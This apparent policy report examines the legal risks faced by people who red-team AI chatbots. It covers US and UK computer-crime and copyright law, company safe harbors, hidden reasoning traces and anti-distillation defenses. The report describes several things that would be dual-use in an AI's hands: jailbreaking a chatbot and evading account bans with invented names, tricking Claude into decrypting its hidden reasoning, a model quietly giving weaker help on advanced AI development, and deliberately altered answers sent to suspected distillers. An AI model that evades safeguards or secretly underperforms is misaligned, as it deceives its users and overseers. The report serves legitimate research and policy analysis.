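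Under the policy, breaking a website's terms isn't enough for a charge. Its examples include using a pseudonym on a social network that bans pseudonyms and creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, as the academics in *Sandvig* planned to do. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA. If that section advises against a charge, they must inform the deputy attorney general before going ahead.

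The policy binds only federal prosecutors. Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy* notes that companies can still bring civil suits under the CFAA. They can also sue for breach of contract, and state and foreign prosecutors can apply their own computer-crime laws. The department can rewrite the policy without Congress's approval, and defendants generally can't enforce its internal rules in court.

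The word "security" leaves another gap in the policy. If a tester gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's messages, almost anyone would call that a security flaw. If the chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a painkiller to someone who asks politely, nobody has broken into anything, and a prosecutor could reasonably call the chatbot a bad product rather than an insecure one. Researchers call the study of these failures trustworthiness research. Companies have mostly used security language against outsiders, but here it helps outsiders, because a tester who reports a "vulnerability" has a better claim to the policy's protection than one who reports a "harmful answer".

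### One test, several laws

Suppose an independent researcher in Chicago wants to know how easily a popular chatbot gives dangerous advice. The researcher opens an account and begins asking 500 prepared questions about overdoses and homemade explosives, using jailbreak prompts whenever the model refuses. A filter closes the account after 200 questions, so the researcher opens three more under invented names to ask the rest. The researcher also tests whether the chatbot will produce sexual images of real adults and of children. The published report gives the success rates and some of the prompts.

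The breach is the easiest part of a contract claim to prove. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, forbid both bypassing safeguards and giving false registration details. Proving damages would be harder. The company could point to customers it lost because of the report, but a judge rejected that kind of claim when X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. An individual tester might still run out of money before getting such a ruling.

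The first account probably creates no criminal liability under the CFAA, since after *Van Buren* it is not a crime to ask a forbidden question through a valid login. The invented names resemble the pseudonyms in the Justice Department's examples. Returning after the ban is riskier because the company had withdrawn its permission, so the researcher would need the good-faith exception. The exception fits the jailbreaks fairly well, since they defeat a safeguard, but it may not cover dangerous answers that the chatbot gave without a jailbreak.

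The company could also bring its own CFAA suit if a court counted the work of tracing the accounts toward the $5,000 minimum loss. At $200 an hour, 25 hours of its engineers' time would be enough. Illinois has its own law against computer tampering, and state prosecutors can enforce it without consulting federal officials.

Section 1201 applies only if the company's barriers control access to a copyrighted work. A model's answers are unlikely to qualify, because text written by an AI mostly has no copyright. The model's software is more likely to, although the researcher never receives a copy of it. An exemption exists for good-faith security research, but it requires either a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorization. It therefore protects someone who tests an open-weight model on their own computer, but covers testing a chatbot on its maker's servers only with the maker's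 permission.

Publishing working prompts before the company has had a chance to block them could weaken a researcher's claim of good faith. Under the Justice Department's definition, good faith depends partly on how the researcher uses the findings, and early release makes it harder to argue that the purpose was to protect users. Publishing the success rates but withholding the prompts for a few weeks would be safer, though readers could not check the results until the prompts were released.

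### The exemption that the Copyright Office refused

Anyone seeking one of the exemptions from Section 1201 granted every three years must show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the ban on circumvention harms lawful uses of copyrighted works or probably will, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's final rule (2024).

In the 2024 round, supporters asked for an exemption for trustworthiness research on AI systems. HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) makes their main argument. HPC is the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes security research. The *Ex Parte Letter* cites a widely signed open letter as evidence that researchers were avoiding this work because it lacked the legal protection that security research has.

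The Copyright Office refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, agreed that the trustworthiness of AI matters but thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she concluded that the harms came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from Section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these requests, disagreed and would have supported an exemption similar to the one for security research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that another official at the Office, Suzy Wilson, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201".

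Perlmutter's reasoning is sound for the most common problem, since an exemption from a copyright law won't reopen the Chicago researcher's account if a company closes it. A researcher in court might even be able to cite the refusal as a sign that Section 1201 has little to do with testing a chatbot. But the Office didn't rule that jailbreaking a hosted model is lawful.

The refusal is also harder to defend now in one respect. Since Reddit's claims over SearchGuard survived in July 2026, researchers who send thousands of automated prompts and disguise them to avoid a filter have had a more concrete reason to worry about legal risk.

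The next exemptions are due in October 2027. In the last round, the Office published its proposals a year before the final rule, so on the same schedule most of the debate would fall between late 2026 and the summer of 2027. Supporters can now cite actual lawsuits, but they would still have to explain why a ruling about search results threatens people who question a chatbot.

### When the test itself is a crime

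The picture test exposes the researcher to much more serious charges. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 punishes publishing sexual images of identifiable adults, real or fake, without their consent, so the researcher can largely avoid liability under it by leaving those pictures out of the report. But merely having sexual images of children can be a crime.

Federal law counts a computer-generated picture as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from one of a real child engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Courts are still working out how far the law can reach pictures that involve no real child, and few lawyers would advise a client to risk prosecution in the meantime. The statute has no exception for research, and the Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't protect researchers here because it covers only the CFAA.

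The statute offers a narrow defense to someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, but this is little use for systematic testing. If a filter fails on 3 percent of prompts, a test with 100 prompts would produce three illegal images on average, which is enough to rule out the defense. The researcher also could not call the images an accident after asking for them. Because the statute also punishes attempts, a prosecutor could in theory bring charges even if the chatbot refused every request.

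AI companies face the same problem with their own models. Testers can measure related abilities that are legal to test and infer the rest, but this gives weaker evidence than a direct test. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2025, would encourage developers to screen their training data for abuse imagery and limit the liability of those who do, but it wouldn't cover tests of what a finished model can produce.

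Britain has gone further. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, explains in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) that a tester who inadvertently created an illegal picture would commit an offense. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), a Home Office minister wrote that companies were "legally blocked" from this testing or took a significant legal risk by doing it, so developers couldn't tell when their safeguards had failed. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records the government making the same case to the House of Lords.

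Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), in force since June 29, 2026, lets a minister create a defense for people they have authorized to test technology for these purposes. The defense can cover more than offenses involving pictures of children. The listed offenses include possessing extreme pornography, sharing intimate images without consent, and possessing a "paedophile manual", which a chatbot could write. The act also makes it a crime to possess programs made to generate abuse images, but ministers will be able to let organizations possess them to examine what they do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

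The act protects no one until a minister makes regulations and authorizes the tester. The minister can also attach conditions and charge fees. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers. If the Chicago researcher moved to London, the new power wouldn't help unless the minister approved an individual with no organization. Requiring approval is easier to defend here than in most testing, because a broad research exception would give people who collect these images an obvious excuse. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* notes that some campaigners thought the measures didn't go far enough.

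### Britain's computer-crime law

The testing defense doesn't extend to the Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's counterpart to the CFAA. That act has no defense for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to add one for researchers who meet certain safeguards. The government then included the reform in a planned National Security Bill, announced in the King's Speech in May 2026. The CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for the change, called it a "genuine turning point", according to The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers*.

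The details disappointed many of the people it was meant to help. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, based on sources briefed on the proposals, reports that the defense would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they couldn't confirm that it was real, and system owners usually want that confirmation before they act. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people hold that accreditation, or 0.4 percent of the nearly 70,000 in the industry.

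This defense wouldn't cover the Chicago researcher's test, because sending jailbreak prompts isn't scanning and the researcher has no accreditation. Accredited people would also have to carry out their tests personally, and the proposals don't address work done by an AI agent. That is a large omission, since agents already do much of the search for software flaws.

Jen Ellis, a cyber policy consultant who advises the government, warned that tying protection to professional credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office replied that it was still refining the proposal. Peers raised the reform again during a debate on another bill, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*.

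For now, British researchers depend on prosecutors' discretion. One told The Record that they had admitted to a senior police officer that they entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. That may well have been right, but an insurer or employer can't rely on that kind of assurance.

### Promises from the companies

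Changing the law is slow, so some researchers have asked AI companies to make promises of their own. The best-known proposal is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. They reviewed leading AI companies' policies and found that terms of service and account bans discouraged honest testing as well as misuse. Some companies had researcher access programs, but Longpre and colleagues considered these too narrow and too dependent on the companies to replace independent work.

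"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research in the public interest and follow established rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would also protect their accounts from closure. For example, a university or another trusted body could vouch for researchers, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals from researchers whose accounts were closed.

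The Chicago researcher would need both a legal and a technical safe harbor. The legal one would remove the threat of a suit, but the researcher would still be locked out after 200 questions. The technical one would make the three extra accounts unnecessary, which would remove most of the risk under the CFAA. Neither could make the images of children legal, because a company can't waive criminal law.

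Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is about who decides what counts as good faith. Meta and Anthropic both offered some protection at the time but left the decision to their "sole discretion", so a company that disliked a report could decide that its author hadn't acted in good faith. In their policy proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who expose flaws.

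In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which focuses on what happens after someone finds a flaw. They want standard reports that describe a flaw and how to reproduce it, disclosure programs with legal protection at every major developer, and a central system for passing reports on. A central system would help because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so a tester who reports it only through OpenAI's bounty may leave Google and Anthropic exposed.

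Around the same time, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

HackerOne (2026) has since written the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt. An adopter agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, exempt it from some restrictive terms, and support the researcher if someone else sues. HackerOne's legal chief, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on the Justice Department's policy.

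Treating the research as authorized protects researchers more than a promise not to sue. Liability under the CFAA and most state computer-crime laws depends on whether the owner gave permission, so an adopter's consent should protect the researcher from prosecutors as well as from the company. The consent covers only systems the adopter owns or controls. If a startup adopts the safe harbor for a medical chatbot that runs on Claude, it can't give permission on Anthropic's behalf. HackerOne's announcement names no adopters. It lists Anthropic as a customer, but customers don't automatically adopt the safe harbor.

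Several large companies have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against evaluators, legally or technically, for testing or publishing results. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data. These commitments come close to both of Longpre and colleagues' safe harbors, but each company sets its own criteria for admitting evaluators.

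| Company | EU Code's safety chapter, 2025 | Company's own rule for outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Can approve a project; in 2024, judged good faith at its "sole discretion" |
| Google | Signed | No research exception in its 2025 Gemini API terms |
| Meta | Refused to sign | In 2024, judged good faith at its "sole discretion" |
| OpenAI | Signed | Pays admitted bounty hunters, who must keep their findings confidential |
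| SpaceXSI, then called xAI | Signed | Exempts an official red team, or anyone with its written consent |

In every row, the company's protection begins once it has accepted the tester. An uninvited researcher gets little from any of these rules.

### Would a safe harbor protect the wrong people?

The usual objection to legal exemptions for research is that criminals would call themselves researchers. Patrick Vallance, the British science minister, warned that poorly controlled exemptions could create loopholes for criminals and undermine investigations, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. AI companies have a similar worry. A competitor collecting training data could claim to be running a large evaluation, and the prompts might look much the same.

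Supporters of reform in Britain reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws, and that none of them has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This evidence is useful, but it comes from an industry that wants the change, and these countries may have had problems they didn't report.

The stronger reply is that good faith depends on what people do, which investigators can check. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, the company's guide to its older policy for ordinary security research, excludes research done for extortion. It also tells companies and researchers who disagree about good faith to look to common best practices in security research. Researchers can cite those practices in a dispute, whereas a "sole discretion" clause gives them no standard to cite. But no outside reviewer will consider their argument unless the company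 agrees to one.

A distiller would have difficulty meeting such a standard. If a company that had sent a chatbot 13 million prompts, as MiniMax allegedly did to Claude, claimed to have been evaluating it, the company would have to produce a research plan and results. It would also have to explain why those results required millions of answers about programming, and show that it hadn't trained a competing model on the answers. The Chicago researcher could meet the same standard with 500 questions and a published report.

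A technical safe harbor is riskier, because the company has to decide while the prompts are still arriving. If it leaves every self-described researcher's account open, it may help someone build a weapon, and judging that person's good faith a year later won't undo the harm. Requiring researchers to register in advance would reduce the danger, but it would exclude some independent testers, as Britain's accreditation rule would. A reasonable compromise would be for the company to let anyone register with a name and a research plan, keep the strictest filters in place for the most dangerous subjects, and give researchers a quick appeal when it closes their accounts. The company would still make mistakes, but testers could appeal instead of opening new accounts to finish their work.

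## What the labels have changed in research practice

Researchers who drop a project on a lawyer's advice rarely publish anything about it. The evidence is much better for changes that companies announce, such as hiding a model's reasoning.

### Abandoned work and closed accounts

The clearest record of abandoned projects comes from social media research, not AI research. In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed people who studied X. Reuters reported that respondents had canceled 30 projects, 47 more had stalled, and 27 had moved to another platform. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or their use of its data, and X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate that summer. However, X had also ended free access to its data interface earlier that year, which would have stopped many of these projects anyway.

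In a 2016 survey for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60 percent of the security researchers surveyed said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a vendor to disclose a flaw. This measures reluctance to report flaws, and researchers who won't contact a vendor may still do the research.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of people who test language models. Longpre and colleagues reviewed company policies and found that the rules forbid a good deal of honest testing, but their review doesn't show how many researchers obey them. Many researchers signed the open letter asking for protection, which shows that they were worried but doesn't establish that any of them gave up a study.

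In the individual cases, account restrictions have inconvenienced researchers more than they have stopped them. In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen published evidence that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills. Midjourney closed his account, then closed a second one he had opened to continue. He and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still published their findings in IEEE Spectrum. Lambert writes in Interconnects that open-model developers used to worry deeply about losing access to closed APIs for research or for making public data sets, but that he knew of only one prominent case of restricted corporate accounts before the recent action against Chinese companies.

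Research on jailbreaking has also grown too large to call suppressed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed the instructions in 38 exercises run by people and 190 papers on automated methods. Legal risk may still influence which models researchers choose. Feffer and colleagues aimed all 22,500 attacks in their main experiment at open-weight models, where nobody can close a tester's account. But these models are also cheap to query and don't change between experiments, so choosing them is weak evidence that researchers fear legal action.

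### Hidden reasoning

Companies began hiding reasoning traces before "distillation attack" became a common accusation. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the original. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason. It also wanted to read the raw text for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the model to make that text presentable, and it didn't want customers to see the text in that unpolished form.

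Users who tried to see the model's original reasoning received warnings. Futurism quotes emails accusing them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards" and threatening to end their access to the model. One recipient, Marco Figueroa, ran Mozilla's bounty programs for AI flaws. According to 80 Level, he said the email had put him on the "get banned list" and protested that his jailbreaks were research. Another user reported a warning just for including the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt. These are a handful of accounts from social media, and they don't show that OpenAI banned anyone. In the emails, however, OpenAI did use the language of security to protect something it had partly hidden for commercial reasons.

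The cost to research depends on what a study needs to see. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, separate four kinds of evidence about a model's reasoning:

| Evidence | Open-weight model | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations, the numbers computed inside the model | Available | Company staff and approved partners only |
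| Raw reasoning trace | Available | Mostly hidden |
| Summary of the trace | Anyone can make one | Often available |
| Explanation written for the user | Available | Available |

A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out hesitation, backtracking and corrections, which a reader would need to judge how confident the model was. It can also make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A study of whether a model expresses uncertainty could therefore reach the wrong conclusion if it used only summaries.

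Li and colleagues studied three open-weight reasoning models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the companies accused of distillation. In one experiment, the models checked code for security flaws. The researchers found a pattern in one model's activations associated with identifying a flaw, then suppressed it. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The stated reasoning therefore had some connection to the answer.

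No outsider could do this with Claude or GPT, even if the companies published every reasoning trace, because it requires the weights. Much of the loss therefore comes from companies keeping their weights closed for commercial and safety reasons. Hiding the traces prevents simpler studies, in which people read the reasoning and compare it with what the model did. *Lie to Me* (2026), a large comparison of how faithfully models describe their reasoning, also used open-weight models, so its results may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

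### What Anthropic's defenses cost

Anthropic has since gone further than hiding the text. Its API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and customers send it back with each new message so that Claude can continue. Distillers found that they could sometimes get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the earlier conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that, in response, the API now checks on recent models whether the conversation before a piece of reasoning has changed. If it has, the API returns an error, or the customer can choose to continue without that reasoning. The check applies to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

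Researchers also edit conversations as a basic experimental method. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether Claude sticks to a conclusion after the evidence changes. The psychologist lets Claude reason about a medical case, changes one test result in the original message, and asks for a diagnosis again. Under the new rule, the request fails unless the psychologist removes Claude's earlier reasoning. If Claude then changes its diagnosis, the psychologist can't tell whether the new test result or the missing reasoning caused the change.

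Replication is also harder because, on several models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can use it. If one university submits another's transcript, the API drops the reasoning and answers anyway. Anthropic says the rule also protects privacy, because encrypted reasoning may contain personal information that someone sharing a transcript can't see.

The fullest account of Anthropic's case for hiding reasoning traces is 许 (2026), *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (roughly, "Anthropic reports progress against distillation"), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The company trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A student trained on full traces solved 80.4 percent, compared with 71.8 percent for one trained on summaries. The gap supports hiding the traces, though it doesn't show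 how well a student trained on neither would have done.

Anthropic says its defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. It also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away paying distillers, whose requests amounted to trillions of tokens. Giving up that revenue makes a purely commercial motive for the defenses less likely, although protecting a model from competitors could be worth much more than the lost sales.

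According to 许, the filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 percent of requests. At that rate, an ordinary study with 5,000 prompts would lose fewer than five. The rate is probably higher for people who study reasoning, because their questions resemble the ones the filter is designed to block. For example, it blocks requests for Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, which a linguist might make innocently. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for requests the filter blocks, to make repeated attempts expensive.

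Identity checks are a smaller obstacle for researchers. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking API customers for government identification before they could use some advanced models or receive reasoning summaries. It said a minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules. The checks discourage fake accounts, but they also exclude researchers who work under pseudonyms or live in unsupported countries. All these measures respond to real abuse, since distillers did open false accounts and extract hidden reasoning. The security label probably made the measures easier to defend in public, but any company with valuable reasoning traces would have had reason to adopt some of them anyway.

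### Answers altered on purpose

Hidden restrictions can give researchers false results, while visible ones can be planned around. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI told American AI companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, reports that this applies to "high-confidence" malicious requests and that companies would not tell the user. The advisory's summary uses only the word "suspected", which could cover many more people.

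The reasoning behind the advice is sound but incomplete. A distiller who sees an error message moves to another account, while one who gets slightly worse answers may pay for them and train on them. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested a blunt version of this approach by having the teacher model write solutions that deliberately reached the wrong answer, then substituting them for 5, 15 or 30 percent of its real replies. The false solutions were hard to spot because they matched the style of the real ones.

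A benchmark run could easily trigger the same defense. Suppose a university opens a new account and sends a model 2,000 math questions as fast as the service allows. The agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, so the run looks suspicious from the first hour. If the model would have answered 90 percent correctly, replacing a random share of its answers lowers the score as follows:

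| Answers replaced | Correct answers out of 2,000 | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,800 | 90 percent |
| 5 percent | 1,710 | 85.5 percent |
| 15 percent | 1,530 | 76.5 percent |
| 30 percent | 1,260 | 63 percent |

The university would publish a number that is wrong by up to 27 points and might rank the model below a weaker competitor. If the questions concerned drug doses, it might report a danger that ordinary customers never face. It could check its results by repeating some questions in small batches from other accounts, but distillers also spread requests across accounts. The advisory lists quality checks that detect "defensive countermeasures" as one of the distillers' advanced tactics.

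The defense may also affect ordinary users more than the distillers it targets. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) altered the style of answers so that students learned less from them. The effect became pronounced only when at least 75 percent of the training answers were altered, so a company would have to identify most of a distiller's traffic. A capable model could also rewrite the answers and undo much of the protection. The researchers left the study of harm to ordinary users for future work. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that judgments of whether such a defense is effective depend on assumptions about the attacker's budget, data and access.

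No company has publicly admitted giving false answers to a benchmark run that it mistook for distillation, and a victim might never notice. The closest documented case is Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card (a document about a model's abilities and risks) that Fable would quietly give weaker help with advanced AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that requests that looked like distillation went openly to an older model. Anthropic set the silent limits because it was concerned about speeding up less careful developers, not because of the distillation label, though it also noted that its terms already banned competing models.

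That essay describes the effect on research within a day of the release. Its author, who works on AI safety, had talked to many friends in the field. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the limits, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable. This account covers only one person's circle, but it is the most direct evidence of deterrence in AI research, and uncertainty caused it without any ban. The author also saw a reason for secrecy, since a visible block helps people refine a jailbreak by showing which attempts failed.

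Anthropic made the limits visible after a day of criticism. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false alarms. Lambert welcomed the change in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* but wrote that it didn't fully restore trust. Three months later, the US agencies recommended much the same secrecy against distillers. Anthropic still openly blocks suspected distillation, at least on Fable 5 and 5.1, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.

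Open blocks also distort benchmarks, but evaluators can report the distortion. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from deeplearning.ai, describes how evaluators handled Fable 5. Artificial Analysis included the older model's replies in a blended score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included those replies and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable refused about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Most of these blocks came from biology and cybersecurity filters, so fear of weapons and hacking explains them better than fear of distillation.

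### What researchers publish

Data sets made with closed models often carry warnings about the model owner's terms. Alpaca's makers limited it to academic research in 2023 because of such terms, and Ai2 has attached notes to its training data saying that some of it came from other companies' models and is subject to separate terms. Databricks, a data company, trained a model called Dolly on Alpaca's data, then asked more than 5,000 employees to write 15,000 examples by hand so that a second version could be used commercially. Ordinary contract terms were enough to cause all these changes before American companies were accusing DeepSeek of theft.

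The warnings about OpenAI's terms may not reach people who download copies of the data. A team led by Longpre audited more than 1,800 text data sets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites omitted the license for over 70 percent of them.

Some open projects now train on the outputs of open-weight models instead of closed ones, as Nvidia did with Nemotron. This lowers legal risk, and open models also show their full reasoning, which closed models hide. Hiding it may therefore push Western developers toward Chinese models, the opposite of what the US government wants. The shift is incomplete, since Ai2 still trained its Olmo models on the outputs of both open and closed models.

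Conferences mostly apply older rules. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors whether they respected the licenses and terms of use of the data and models they used, and lets them answer "no" if they justify it. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has advised authors to tell vendors about a flaw 45 to 90 days before publishing it. Carlini and colleagues followed a similar custom when they warned AI companies about their extraction method. The norm of warning vendors first comes from the arguments over software flaws in the Bugtraq era, and it seems to have reached AI research because so many AI researchers came from computer security.

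Feffer and colleagues found that some red-teaming papers withhold their instructions to prevent misuse, while others never describe them. In their experiments, including examples of harm in the instructions led to more successful attacks, while defining the harm led to fewer. Without the instructions, readers can't tell whether a high success rate reflects a weak model or better-written instructions.

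### What researchers have gained

Security framing has also given researchers bounty programs and threat reports. A person who finds a jailbreak can submit it to a bounty program, which would make little sense if companies didn't regard jailbreaks as security flaws. Companies also publish threat reports, a custom from computer security. Anthropic (2026) describes fake dating apps built to defraud their users and surveillance systems designed to identify dissidents, and says the company has a responsibility to disclose such misuse. Outsiders could hardly have studied these cases otherwise, because the evidence was in private accounts. But the company chooses which cases to publish, so readers can't tell from the reports how common each kind of abuse is.

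Researchers can also get better access outside security work. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of how people use the model. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups totals instead of individual conversations to analyze themselves. This protects customers' privacy and lets outsiders ask their own questions, but Anthropic still decides who can ask them.
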